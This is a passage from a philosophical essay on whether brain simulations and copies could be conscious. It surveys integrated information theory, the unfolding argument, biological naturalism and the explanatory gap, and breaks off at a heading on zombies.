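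Functionalists who doubt that a coarse simulation would be conscious can ask for a more detailed one, but supporters of integrated information theory would ask for a different machine. *What we are is more than what we do* says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Chandaria and colleagues describe the theory as functionalist in a wide sense, because the structure it requires can occur in more than one material. The company that builds a permanent circuit for every neuron and a wire for every connection might therefore produce a conscious system even though the company with the rented data centre does not.

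It might also fail, because a chip can have a separate circuit for each neuron and still send all their pulses through one shared channel. An artificial neuron that contains a small conventional processor may also divide into parts rather than count as a single unit.

This second problem affects the surgery Chalmers imagined. If the chips calculate in the ordinary digital way, the theory may imply that Joe gradually loses his experience. Shanahan uses versions of the replacement story to challenge the theory. Its supporters can say, in principle, when the change would happen, and they needn't share Chalmers's view that a sudden change is implausible. According to the theory, only the group of units with the highest φs is conscious, and a small change in wiring can make that a much smaller group. In the six-unit lattice, for example, a slight modification left a complex of four units. But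 supporters still have to accept that Joe is badly wrong about his own experience.

### The unfolding argument

Integrated information theory separates consciousness from behaviour so sharply that it is hard to test, and Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The unfolding argument* that testing it is impossible. They point out that engineers can replace a network with loops with a feed-forward one that gives the same outputs, as in the unrolled version of the two-variable machine. The feed-forward network has a φs of zero, so the theory implies that it is unconscious even if the original was conscious.

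Scientists who want to test this must infer a subject's experience from what it says or does, and the two networks say and do the same things. They can't appeal to the difference in wiring, because they are testing whether that difference matters. If the reports show that the feed-forward network is conscious, the theory is false. If its supporters insist that the network is unconscious anyway, no experiment could support this claim. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) illustrates the problem with a tollbooth circuit that can be built with or without feedback.

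Albantakis and colleagues accept the fact about networks. They treat it as a lesson of the theory that an unconscious system could perform any behaviour a conscious one performs, however complex. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) records replies by Kleiner and by Tsuchiya and colleagues that attack the argument's assumptions. One such reply is that reports aren't our only evidence, since each of us also knows our own experience directly, and that we could test the theory on human brains, where we have good reason to trust reports, and then extend it to machines. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2021) answered that first-person experience can't rescue the theory, because a feed-forward copy of a scientist would be just as sure of its own experience as she is, and would say so.

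The defenders are right that scientists often extend a theory to cases they can't check, but the human evidence here is ambiguous, because loops in a living brain occur together with many other things, such as attention, memory and the ability to report. If experiments found that people are conscious only when their brains have a high Φ, a functionalist could say that a high Φ is how brains happen to carry out the functions that matter. To separate the two explanations, we would need a subject that has the functions without the high Φ, and we can't trust such a subject's reports.

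Functionalists should be careful with this argument, because Erik Hoel, who wrote *Falsification and consciousness* with Johannes Kleiner, has used a version of it against them. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), Hoel asks what would make a theory of consciousness testable. A test compares the experience the theory predicts with the experience a scientist infers from the subject's reports. If the theory depends only on a system's inputs and outputs, the prediction and the inference are based on the same facts, so they can never disagree and the theory can't fail. If the theory depends on the algorithm inside, someone can replace that algorithm with a lookup table or another algorithm that gives the same outputs. The prediction then changes while the reports stay the same, which is the problem Doerig and colleagues found in integrated information theory.

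Hoel argues on this basis that no testable and non-trivial theory could count current language models as conscious. He thinks theories based on continual learning escape the problem, because a fixed substitute can't match a system that keeps changing. A critic could reply that a lookup table covering a long enough series of inputs would also reproduce whatever a learner did over that period. But his argument about language models doesn't depend on whether continual learning escapes the problem. Anyone who dismisses integrated information theory because of the unfolding argument, but denies that lookup tables are conscious, needs to explain what observation supports that denial.

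### Aaronson's grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*. He argued that a high Φ is far too easy to obtain. Some systems with a high Φ only multiply a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, as a device that corrects errors in a signal might.

His simplest example, from the exchange that followed, is a flat square grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbours. Cutting a grid of n gates in half severs about √n connections, and under the definition of Φ used at the time, Φ also grows roughly as √n. A grid with a trillion gates would have a Φ on the order of a million, and a bigger grid would have a higher Φ still. The theory therefore implies that a large enough grid of identical gates would be more conscious than any human.

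Tononi agreed that the grid would be conscious. He compared its experience to that of a person staring at a blank wall, and pointed out that brain areas involved in seeing space also have a grid-like layout. In his view, our sense that a grid couldn't be conscious is no reason to reject a theory that accounts for what we know about our own brains.

Aaronson answered that we have to judge a theory of consciousness partly by the clear cases, because otherwise we can't know whether it is about consciousness. A theory that ranked ice as hotter than boiling water would not be a theory of temperature. His position is the better of the two on method, but it is less certain that a grid is a clear case.

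Later versions of the theory have the same consequence. Albantakis and colleagues hold that a suitable system in working order could have an experience like that of empty space even if all its units were inactive. The definition of Φ has changed since 2014, so Aaronson's growth rate doesn't apply directly. But Albantakis and colleagues' lattice of six simple units has a Φ of 11,452 ibits, 29 times that of the network that Findlay and colleagues' computer failed to match.

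### Measuring Φ and testing the theory

Nobody can say whether 11,452 ibits is a lot by human standards, because nobody has calculated Φ for a brain. A complex of n units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, and up to

2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1

relations among them. For six units that allows 63 distinctions and about 9 × 10¹⁸ relations. Even the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* have about 8 × 10⁹⁰ subsets to examine. Albantakis and colleagues have a formula for adding up the relations without listing them, which helps a great deal with small networks, but it doesn't remove the need to find the distinctions first.

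This doesn't prove the theory false, because a quantity can be real even if we can't compute it. But it does weaken the conclusion about actual computers. We can show that a system as a whole has a φs of zero without the full calculation, by finding a part that the rest can't affect. But we can't work out its fragments' Φ this way. Findlay and colleagues analysed 117 units, whereas a modern processor has billions of transistors, and some of its fragments might be large. Chandaria and colleagues say only that conventional chips are unlikely to have a high Φ.

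The evidence from brains is therefore indirect. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex but contributes little or nothing to consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues attribute this to its division into modules that barely interact, which should keep Φ low. They also suggest that early in deep sleep, groups of cortical neurons stop affecting one another effectively. These findings fit the theory, but rival theories can offer explanations too, such as that the cerebellum takes no part in broadcasting information.

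The Cogitate Consortium (2025) ran a more demanding test, published in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on what each predicted and which results would count against it. Researchers who were committed to neither theory then ran the experiments. They showed 256 people clearly visible images, such as faces and letters, for different lengths of time, and recorded brain activity with three methods, including electrodes inside some patients' skulls.

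Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would carry information about an image, and stay synchronised with one another, for as long as the person saw it. The researchers found the information and some of the lasting activity, but not the lasting synchronisation. They considered its absence a serious challenge to the claim that connections within this region determine what a person experiences. Global workspace theory did no better. The burst of activity it predicted when the image disappeared, as the workspace updated, was mostly absent. The front of the brain also carried less information about the images than the theory's supporters expected.

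The experiment did not measure Φ. The prediction about synchronisation depended on both the theory and assumptions about how the relevant causes would appear in recordings, so a supporter can blame the assumptions for its failure. But if supporters can give up the prediction so easily, its success would have provided little support for the theory. The global workspace theory also expects activity at the back of the brain, so the successful predictions about that region are weak evidence for integrated information theory's further claim that a computer simulating a brain would feel almost nothing.

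## Whether the process can be separated from living tissue

Integrated information theory treats a living cell and a silicon switch alike if they affect their neighbours in the same way. Biologically minded critics of brain simulation doubt that silicon could ever match what cells do, or think being alive matters in itself. These are different claims, but the same people often defend both.

If no coarse description captures what a brain does, process simulations will go wrong, because the chemistry they leave out keeps changing which neurons fire. Someone who holds this view can still expect a computer that calculates the chemistry to be conscious. The claim that only living things have experiences implies nothing about which neurons fire. Even if a simple rule correctly predicted every pulse in a brain, a computer applying the rule wouldn't be alive.

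### Why a brain might have no software

In *Is the mind a program?*, McLean argues that brains lack the scale separation that lets programmers ignore a computer's hardware. He asks for a description of the brain that is simple enough to run on a computer on Earth, predicts the brain's next state without the details it omits, and determines what the person is experiencing. Adding detail improves the predictions but makes the description harder to run, and McLean suspects that any description detailed enough to predict well would be too large to run.

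One of McLean's reasons comes from evolution. Engineers separated software from hardware so that the same program could run on many machines, but no animal has needed to move its mind into another brain. Natural selection also works by making small changes to what already exists. He compares it to a hurried programmer who adds each feature by altering lines all over the existing code, until nobody can change one part without affecting the rest. The philosopher William Wimsatt called this *generative entrenchment*.

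McLean also thinks the separation wastes energy. Neuromorphic computers, whose circuits work more like neurons, can be 10,000 times as efficient as ordinary processors. Seth adds that a digital computer has to keep correcting errors, since a program gives the same result on every machine only if each 1 stays a 1. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this "immortal" computation, because the program can outlast any machine it runs on. He distinguishes it from "mortal" computation, which saves energy by being tied to one piece of hardware and ends when that hardware fails. Seth thinks brains are too efficient to be doing immortal computation.

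Seth also describes an experiment in which artificial selection produced this kind of entanglement in silicon. Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary procedure to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the circuits depended on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. Thompson tried to remove the dependence on temperature by evolving his circuits in fridges set at different temperatures.

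The fridge example shows a weakness in the evolutionary argument. A circuit that has to work in several fridges can't rely on one temperature. Similarly, a brain has to keep working while the animal grows, goes hungry, runs a fever and loses neurons. Natural selection therefore favours brains whose large-scale activity is insensitive to some small-scale conditions, even though no mind ever had to move. But selection can only make brains insensitive to conditions that vary. No animal has had to think without a metabolism, so we shouldn't expect evolution to have made thinking independent of it.

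The argument from energy explains why brains, which evolved with limited energy, might lack neat layers. But it doesn't show that a less efficient machine couldn't reproduce what brains do.

### Chemistry that changes the firing

Physiological evidence bears more directly on whether coarse models work. The firing rule simply adds up a neuron's inputs. Real inputs arrive on branches called dendrites, and signals that land close together on one branch can combine there before they reach the cell body. The same number of pulses can therefore have different effects depending on where they arrive.

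Other influences bypass the synapses. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and noradrenaline act over large areas of the brain. The currents around active neurons create an electric field that can slightly shift the voltage of nearby cells. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, send out waves of calcium that alter the activity of neurons.

The calcium waves travel with the help of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. In a passage taken from Cao, McLean uses ATP to show how entangled these influences are. Outside the cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness in mammals. Inside a neuron, ATP is a source of another signalling molecule, which can take less than a second to change how the neuron responds to the next stimulus. That molecule also helps control the cell's calcium, and so how much transmitter the cell releases. A model that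 used only the average amount of ATP might therefore predict the wrong pulses. Tracking ATP in detail would require including whatever affects its movement, such as temperature and electric fields, which have causes of their own.

Readers who commented on McLean's essay thought he was asking for too much. One had a laptop with a wiring fault that affected what it did. No description of the laptop's software would mention the fault, but the laptop was still running software. McLean agreed that software's independence from hardware comes in degrees, and said brains have less of it than people expect.

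Another reader suggested that a simulation without ATP might only be missing a source of error. The brain might have enough redundancy to compute the same functions anyway, so McLean needed to find a mechanism that plays a major role. He answered that there are many candidates and that one of them probably does. Suppose, for illustration, that there are twenty, each with an independent 10% chance of mattering. The probability that at least one matters is

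1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

This is a good reason to think that firing-rule models are incomplete, as the fruit fly model's missing chemistry also suggests. It is weaker evidence that a complete model would need too much computing power, because some of the missing chemistry may be easy to add. For example, a model might capture the effect of adenosine with one slowly changing number for each small region of the brain.

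### Noise, fever and coffee

A functionalist can also treat the smallest influences as noise, as Chalmers did with rounding errors. A program that uses a random number generator at every step still follows an algorithm.

Whether a model can replace an omitted molecular influence with chance depends on how long that influence lasts. Suppose a neuron receives the same input ten times a day and fires on half of all occasions, depending on a molecular condition that the model leaves out. If the condition changes at random between inputs, the model can replace it with a coin toss. Both the neuron and the model will then fire all ten times on one day in 1,024, since (½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. But if the condition is set each morning and lasts until night, the neuron will fire all ten times on half of all days, while the model will still do so on one day in 1,024.

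Random numbers can therefore stand in for influences that leave no trace, whereas the model has to include those that persist. Neuroscientists could find out which are which. Seth describes measures that test whether a coarse description is *informationally closed*, meaning that knowledge of the finer details would not improve its predictions. If S is the coarse state and *m* the fine detail, the condition is

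P(next S | S, *m*) = P(next S | S).

This is a probabilistic condition related to the dynamical closure that Kanai and Ma require. Seth warns that we can't assume brains satisfy it, but we can't assume they don't either.

People stay conscious through small physical changes in the brain, which is evidence that consciousness doesn't require every physical detail to be exact. A fever warms all the brain's ion channels by a degree or two, coffee blocks some adenosine receptors, and a small stroke can kill neurons without the patient noticing.

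McLean denies only that a practical simulation would have *the same* experience as the brain it copies. But a person's experience also changes when he has a fever, and we would hardly call a copy a failure for differing from its original by that much. One reader proposed a similar standard, that a simulation should differ from him no more than he differs from his usual self when very short of sleep. He thought such a simulation would be both feasible and conscious.

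However, people stay conscious when a fever alters the brain's metabolism or coffee blocks one of its signals, but this doesn't show that consciousness could survive without any metabolism, as it would have to in a process simulation. We can't settle the matter by cutting off a brain's fuel, because its neurons would soon stop firing too, and we couldn't tell which loss had made the person unconscious.

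### Biological computationalism

Milinkovic and Aru build a theory on this evidence in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (December 2025). They agree that brains compute, but think the computation is inseparable from the matter that performs it. Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026) presents the theory as a third path between computational functionalism and biological naturalism.

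Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* summarizes the theory in two claims. First, brains process information at many scales at once, and no scale can be separated from the others, which saves energy. Second, brains combine discrete and continuous computation because they consist largely of fluid. A neuron's pulse is discrete, since the neuron either fires or doesn't. The electric field around the neuron varies smoothly and can affect when it next fires. A digital program has to calculate the field at a limited number of points, then the pulses, then the field again, in steps set by a clock.

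Chandaria and colleagues note that Milinkovic and Aru don't restrict consciousness to carbon-based life. On Milinkovic and Aru's view, a device made of something else could be conscious if it computed in the same hybrid way, with no clear division between scales and with energy use shaping what it does. SciTechDaily's *The Brain's Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness* describes the task as finding "the right kind of computing matter".

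*Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) welcomes the term "biological computation" but repeats the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question of why consciousness should be inseparable from living tissue when other things the body does, such as controlling movement, are not. The brain circuits that move an arm are as entangled with living tissue as any others, yet engineers control robot arms with ordinary chips. So entanglement in the brain doesn't stop a different kind of machine from performing the same function.

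Milinkovic and Aru could fairly answer that we judge an arm controller by where the arm goes and a chess program by its moves, but that experience may not be a task we can judge by its results. They would still need a reason to connect experience with the brain's style of computing, and saving energy isn't an obvious one. If brains integrate their scales because this saves energy, then a machine that kept the scales apart would use more energy, but it isn't clear why it would also have no experiences.

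Seth points out another drawback of widening the meaning of "computation". Many people were drawn to computational functionalism because a computation can run on different kinds of hardware. If only certain materials can perform the computations that matter, the theory still counts as computational functionalism but loses much of that appeal.

### Seth's route from perception to metabolism

None of this requires anything to be alive. Thompson's circuits were inseparable from their hardware, which was silicon. Seth goes further in an April 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He defends a form of biological naturalism which holds that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. The article starts with perception and works down to the chemistry of the cell.

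According to the theory of *predictive processing*, the brain constantly predicts the signals from the senses, compares its predictions with what arrives, and corrects itself to reduce the error. When you see a coffee cup, your experience corresponds to the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals from your eyes. Seth calls this a "controlled hallucination" because the brain generates the content and the senses constrain it.

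The brain also makes predictions about the inside of the body, but mainly to control it. For example, your blood pressure rises briefly when you stand up, which prevents you from fainting. The prediction works as a target, and the body changes its own state until the prediction comes true. Seth thinks emotions and moods feel good or bad because they come from predictions about how well the body is doing, whereas visual experiences present objects in space because they come from predictions about what is out there.

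Seth then traces this regulation down to the single neuron, which also has to keep its own chemistry within limits and continually rebuilds its own parts. Biologists call such self-production *autopoiesis*. A car factory lacks it, because it makes cars rather than itself. Seth infers that the predictions behind experience depend on a process that extends down into living matter, with no level at which we could swap the material and keep the process.

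The *free energy principle* is supposed to join the two ends of this argument. It starts from the fact that a living thing can survive in only a few of its possible states. A signal *s* is surprising to the extent that it is improbable for a creature of that kind, and its *surprisal* is −ln p(*s*). If the probabilities follow a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ, the surprisal is, apart from a constant,

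(*s* − μ)² / 2σ².

If a body expects to be at 37 degrees, with a spread of half a degree, the formula gives 0.5 at 37.5 degrees and 18 at 40 degrees. A body that keeps its surprisal low will therefore stay close to 37 degrees, which keeps it alive. Variational free energy is never smaller than the surprisal and depends only on signals available to the organism. Under standard assumptions, an organism reduces its free energy by reducing prediction errors, so perceiving a cup and regulating temperature are instances of one process.

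Seth's boldest suggestion is that this quantity is "in some physical sense" the same as the free energy of thermodynamics, which drives metabolism. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the equivalence means. He supports it partly with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. But that minimum applies to laptops as much as to neurons. It shows that making predictions takes energy in any physical device, but gives no reason to think that the device has to be alive.

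### Biological naturalism without prediction

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's conclusion but rejects this argument for it. He argues that animals act to get things done, whether or not the results make their sensations more predictable. A male funnel-web spider can live safely in his den for years, ambushing prey, but he has to leave to mate. Staying longer avoids surprises but brings him no closer to having offspring.

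Seth's answer to cases like this was that living things must let some conditions change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a way of keeping anything the same, since the spider's body is doing perfectly well in the den. Corals are another example. They release their eggs and sperm into the sea, which succeeds only if other corals do the same at about the same time. A coral never receives any signal of whether its timing was good, so good timing can't consist in making its later sensations less surprising.

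These cases count against the claim that everything a living thing does serves to reduce surprise. They weaken the middle part of Seth's argument less, because the spider still has to regulate his body on his way to a mate. Godfrey-Smith can give up the free energy principle and keep his doubts about silicon, because those doubts concern physical features of nervous systems, such as their large-scale electrical rhythms.

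In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block suggests that experience may depend on the physical mechanism that fills a causal role rather than on the role itself. If so, a machine could reproduce all the causal patterns that computational functionalists care about and still lack experience.

One candidate for the mechanism is electrochemical signalling, the movement of ions that carries a neuron's pulse. Christian de Weerd, who reviewed this literature for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, says that biological naturalists offer such candidates very tentatively, and that nobody has made clear what a full explanation would look like. He also separates the claim that a conscious system must be alive from the weaker claim that it must have some particular biological property. The distinction would matter if a laboratory built a device that moved ions across membranes but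 never grew, fed or repaired itself. Someone who thinks the signalling is the crucial property could regard it as a candidate for consciousness, while Seth would presumably want to know whether it was alive.

### Is life necessary, or only always present?

The philosopher Leonard Dung has put Seth's reasoning into a short form, which *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* repeats and builds on:

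1. Only living systems can have a certain feature F.
2. Nothing is conscious without F.
3. Therefore only living systems are conscious.

Most of Seth's candidates for F make one premise or the other doubtful. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* concentrates on the first. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI systems. Some neuromorphic chips run in continuous time and depend on precise timing, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind. Even self-maintenance might be useful enough for someone to build it into a machine. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that a robot could be autopoietic and that desktop computers arguably already are.

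The other premise needs evidence that F makes a difference to experience. Matthias Michel, another of Seth's commentators, finds no such evidence. He notes that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that we go on breathing, digesting and fighting infections under general anaesthesia.

| Candidate for F | Could a machine that isn't alive have it? | Is it also present without consciousness? |
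|---|---|---|
| Predicting sensory signals | Yes | Probably, in unconscious perception |
| Continuous dynamics and precise timing | Yes, in some neuromorphic chips | Yes, in much of the body |
| Keeping internal conditions within limits | Yes, in a suitable robot | Yes, under anaesthesia |
| Self-production | Disputed | Yes, in bacteria |
| Metabolism | Depends on the definition | Yes, in dreamless sleep |

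The right-hand column doesn't refute Seth. He says only that life is necessary for consciousness, and a necessary condition can be present without the thing that depends on it, as oxygen can be present without fire. But the column does show that we can't learn whether metabolism contributes anything to experience by comparing waking people with anaesthetised ones, because metabolism continues in both.

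The definition of metabolism raises a further problem. If we define it by its biochemistry, no silicon machine can have it, but then consciousness is limited to carbon-based systems, which Seth doesn't want to claim. If we define it as taking in fuel and using it to rebuild one's own parts, an advanced machine might do that, and Seth would be willing to call the machine alive. The first premise then becomes true more or less by definition, and only the second can rule out ordinary computers.

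*Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth's article, cites the existence of hybrids of evolved and engineered material as one reason to doubt that anyone can draw "convincing limits" around the possible substrates of consciousness.

Kleiner argues that biological naturalists face a dilemma. If they define life by properties that engineers will soon be able to build, they may have to say that the resulting machines are alive. Otherwise, they can keep switching to whatever properties machines lack at the time. Kleiner avoids the dilemma by defining biological naturalism without mentioning life. Putnam had said that creatures capable of pain share a certain description as probabilistic automata. Kleiner broadens this to any mathematical description, and defines biological naturalism as the view that no such description exists.

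The definition avoids the dilemma, but it seems to conflict with what most biological naturalists believe. Suppose scientists discovered that pain requires a particular flow of ions in living cells, and wrote equations for the flow that fitted every creature in pain. Most biological naturalists would see this as support for their view, but by Kleiner's definition the view would probably be false. He adds that his version would rule out artificial consciousness to the extent that making something requires a formal description of it, but people grow tissue in laboratories without having one.

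Seth's simplest argument is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. Critics object that this treats a correlation among animals as a requirement. The same animals also have neurons and a common ancestor, so the correlation supports those as requirements equally well. Everything that flew under its own power was alive until people built aircraft, which showed that flight doesn't require life. Flying is something a body does, however, so the example doesn't show that consciousness will turn out the same way. Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument. He uses the correlation mainly to suggest that biological naturalism is no more speculative than computational functionalism, and it is reasonable evidence for that modest claim.

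Better evidence would come from a case in which metabolism changed but firing did not. Seth reports a proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, and the electromagnetic fields that mitochondria generate. If a drug altered those fields and abolished experience while the neurons kept firing in the same pattern, that would be evidence against functionalists who think only firing matters for consciousness. But the patient's reports would stay the same too, so researchers would struggle to show that the experience had gone. If the drug also changes the firing, as anaesthetics do, functionalists can explain the loss of consciousness as easily as Lane can.

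### Simulating the metabolism as well

Suppose engineers added everything the biologists asked for, so that their program calculated each molecule of sugar and ATP, the repair of every membrane, the glia and the electric fields. The program might need more computing power than anyone will ever have, but it would no longer be a coarse description, so McLean's objection to practical simulations would not apply. Milinkovic and Aru's objection would be harder to meet, because the computer would still calculate the brain's continuous activity in separate steps.

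In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay for general readers, Seth writes that a simulation at any level of detail will be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness, and he thinks it probably isn't. However much ATP the program calculates, the computer still gets its power from the wall socket. If an operator pauses the program for a week, the simulated cells will be unchanged, whereas living neurons would die if they went a week without fuel. Seth's argument relies on metabolism keeping the organism going, and the simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything going.

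Seth leaves open whether consciousness depends on intrinsic properties of living matter or on very fine-grained functions. Even the second option doesn't imply that a simulation would be conscious. The functions he has in mind include their materials, as digestion includes food, so a computer can calculate them at any level of detail without performing them.

Seth also sees "something of a contradiction" in hoping to survive as an extremely detailed simulation. People want the detail because they suspect that abstract neural networks leave out something that matters, and he thinks this should make them doubt that computation is enough. The charge is too strong, since someone can consistently want the chemistry in the program because it affects which state follows which, and still believe that experience requires only that sequence of states. This is a cautious form of computational functionalism,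 though Seth is right that adding detail does not support it.

Seth thinks engineers would do better to build a machine that really maintains itself. A robot with a limited battery and parts that wear out could have a real, non-biological form of self-regulation, though he doesn't think this would amount to self-production. Ron Chrisley and Shardlow describe a "missing middle" in the debate, the possibility that consciousness depends on a non-computational kind of physical organisation that isn't limited to living tissue. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends a view called metabolic physicalism, agrees that this is the most plausible route to artificial consciousness. Chrisley thinks computation might still be one of several necessary ingredients. *From Maps to Metabolism* answers that this means only that some of the physical processes involved happen to have a computational description.

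A process can be something other than computation without depending on living tissue, as a steam engine's governor shows. The governor has two heavy balls that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and close a valve, which slows the engine down. Seth uses it as an example of a device that regulates without computing. It isn't alive either, and an engineer could make the balls out of iron or brass.

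Biologists can grow living brain tissue without a body. These cerebral organoids, small brain-like structures usually grown from human stem cells, have a metabolism and real neurons but no senses or limbs. Seth is more worried that an organoid might become conscious by accident than that a language model might.

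## Whether experience can be derived from a physical or functional description

If researchers found the feature that consciousness depends on, whether a program, a high Φ or a metabolism, they could predict which copies of a brain would be conscious. They might still be unable to explain why anything with that feature has experiences at all. Chemists can explain why a glass of H₂O molecules is wet, and many reductionists have hoped for the same kind of explanation of experience.

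### How a reduction explains

In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel described reduction as a kind of derivation. Scientists reduce one theory to another by deducing its laws from those of the other theory, with the help of *bridge laws* that connect the vocabularies of the two. The textbook example is the law relating the pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of a gas. A molecule of mass *m* that bounces at speed *v* between two walls a distance *L* apart hits one of them every 2*L*/*v* seconds. Its momentum changes by 2*mv* each time, so it exerts an average force of *mv*²/*L*. Adding up the forces from *N* molecules moving in all directions gives

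pV = ⅔ N × (average kinetic energy of a molecule).

This follows from mechanics but doesn't include temperature. The bridge law equates the average kinetic energy with (3/2)*kT*, where *k* is a constant. Substituting it gives the gas law, *pV* = *NkT*.

A reduction of pain in this style would come cheaply. Suppose people are in pain exactly when certain nerve fibres called C-fibres fire. (Philosophers use C-fibres as a stand-in for whatever the real process is.) With that as a bridge law, we can deduce from neuroscience that stepping on a nail hurts. But a dualist could accept the same bridge law and regard it as a link between two different things. Jaegwon Kim, whose book on the subject appeared in 2005, therefore set a stricter standard. His model has three steps, shown here for heredity:

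1. Define the thing by its causal role. A gene is whatever passes traits from parents to offspring.
2. Find what fills the role. In people, it is DNA.
3. Explain how it does so. Each of DNA's two strands can serve as a template for a new copy of the other, and the order of the units along a strand determines which proteins a cell makes.

Heredity is just the passing on of traits, so anyone who understands how copying DNA does this doesn't need to ask why heredity accompanies the copying.

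Roles also help to establish identities, such as that water, the clear liquid in rain and lakes, is H₂O. Chalmers and Jackson (2001) argue in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* that someone who had the concept of water and knew enough about how H₂O molecules behave and appear could work out this identity without further observation.

They don't think this requires an exact definition of water, because we can often tell whether a concept applies to a case without being able to define it. Suppose Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. We can see that Smith's belief is true but isn't knowledge, even though philosophers have failed for decades to define knowledge.

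### Levine's explanatory gap

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compared two similar statements: heat is the motion of molecules, and pain is the firing of C-fibres. If heat is molecular motion, physicists can explain why it makes mercury expand and some gases rise. Levine thought that once we understand how molecular motion causes such effects, nothing about heat is left to explain.

Learning about C-fibres would explain much about pain. A sharp object excites nerve endings, which excite C-fibres, and these make the hand pull away. But pain also has a certain feel, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres seems to explain why it has that feel rather than another. Levine called this an *explanatory gap*.

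Heat also feels like something, but scientists could explain heat without explaining the feeling of warmth, by treating that feeling as an effect heat has on people. We can't explain pain this way, because a pain that didn't feel like anything would hardly be a pain.

In Levine's view, identifying pain with a functional role instead of C-fibre firing doesn't solve the problem. If pain is whatever state is caused by injury and leads to wincing, we can still ask why a state with that role should hurt. The same problem arises for colour. A full account of how the eye and brain process light from a ripe apple and from a cucumber would explain how we tell them apart, yet it seems just as easy to imagine each kind of processing accompanied by the other's experience.

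Levine considered whether the link between physical or functional states and experience might be a brute fact, since explanations have to stop somewhere. Physicists can't derive the strength of gravity from anything more basic, but they don't regard falling bodies as unexplained. He answered that only highly organised systems have minds, and that it would be odd for a brute fact to appear at that level if everything else such systems do follows from their parts.

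Levine concluded that we can't see how materialism could be true of experience, not that materialism is false. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he has since moved towards strong emergentism, roughly the view that experience is something new that its physical basis doesn't account for.

### The argument from structure and dynamics

We might blame the gap on how little anyone knows about the brain. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, argues that more knowledge of the same kind would not close it:

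1. A physical description of the world specifies only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged, what quantities they have and how these change.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, we can deduce only further truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about consciousness are not truths about structure and dynamics.
4. Therefore we can't deduce truths about consciousness from a physical description.

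Physicists describe an electron's charge, for example, with a number and with laws about how charged things push and pull one another. A future theory might replace electrons with something stranger, but physicists would presumably describe that by its quantities and behaviour too.

The claim that only structure and dynamics can be deduced from structure and dynamics still allows for surprises. Someone who knew everything about the molecules of air and water could deduce that hurricanes would form, but a hurricane is a large pattern of movement, which is itself structure and dynamics.

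To show that consciousness is different, Chalmers relies partly on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red, which she could not have deduced from everything she knew. (Jackson no longer accepts the argument, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *There's Something About Mary* notes.)

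The argument needs careful wording, because Chalmers elsewhere defines spatial terms by the experiences that spatial things cause. If "square" means roughly "whatever normally causes experiences of squareness", then a description of something square implies a truth about experience. Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers used this to argue that one of his premises is trivially false. Roelofs replies in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* that a small change to the premise avoids the problem.

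A more serious objection is that experiences have structure too. For example, orange looks more like red than like green. Integrated information theory goes further and identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects. Chalmers replies that orange and red resemble each other in how they look, and that we can know all about an abstract structure without knowing that it looks like anything. Integrated information theory also starts from experience, so even a perfect match between the two structures would not be a derivation of experience from physics.

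### Complete knowledge of each copy

Suppose an engineer has built all three copies of a woman's brain and has a complete description of each. For the physical duplicate, the description gives the position and motion of every molecule. For the substrate simulation, it gives every number that stands for a molecule and every voltage in the computer. For the process simulation, it gives the whole algorithm, including the firing rule and all the connections. The engineer burns the duplicate's hand and gives the two simulations the corresponding signals. She can deduce that all three will cry out and exactly how they will describe the burn. If Chalmers is right, she can't deduce from any of the descriptions that the burn hurts.

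She would probably be sure the duplicate was in pain, but only because she has the same kind of brain, not because of anything in the list of molecules.

More detail would not help her derive experience. The levels in Sandberg and Bostrom's table differ in how many quantities a program tracks, so moving down the table only adds structure and dynamics. If she simulated metabolism, she could explain how each cell stays alive, but she could still ask why staying alive should feel like anything.

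The gap therefore favours neither identity theorists nor functionalists. The objection that an algorithm could never explain how a burn feels also seems to apply to a list of ion flows.

### Zombies

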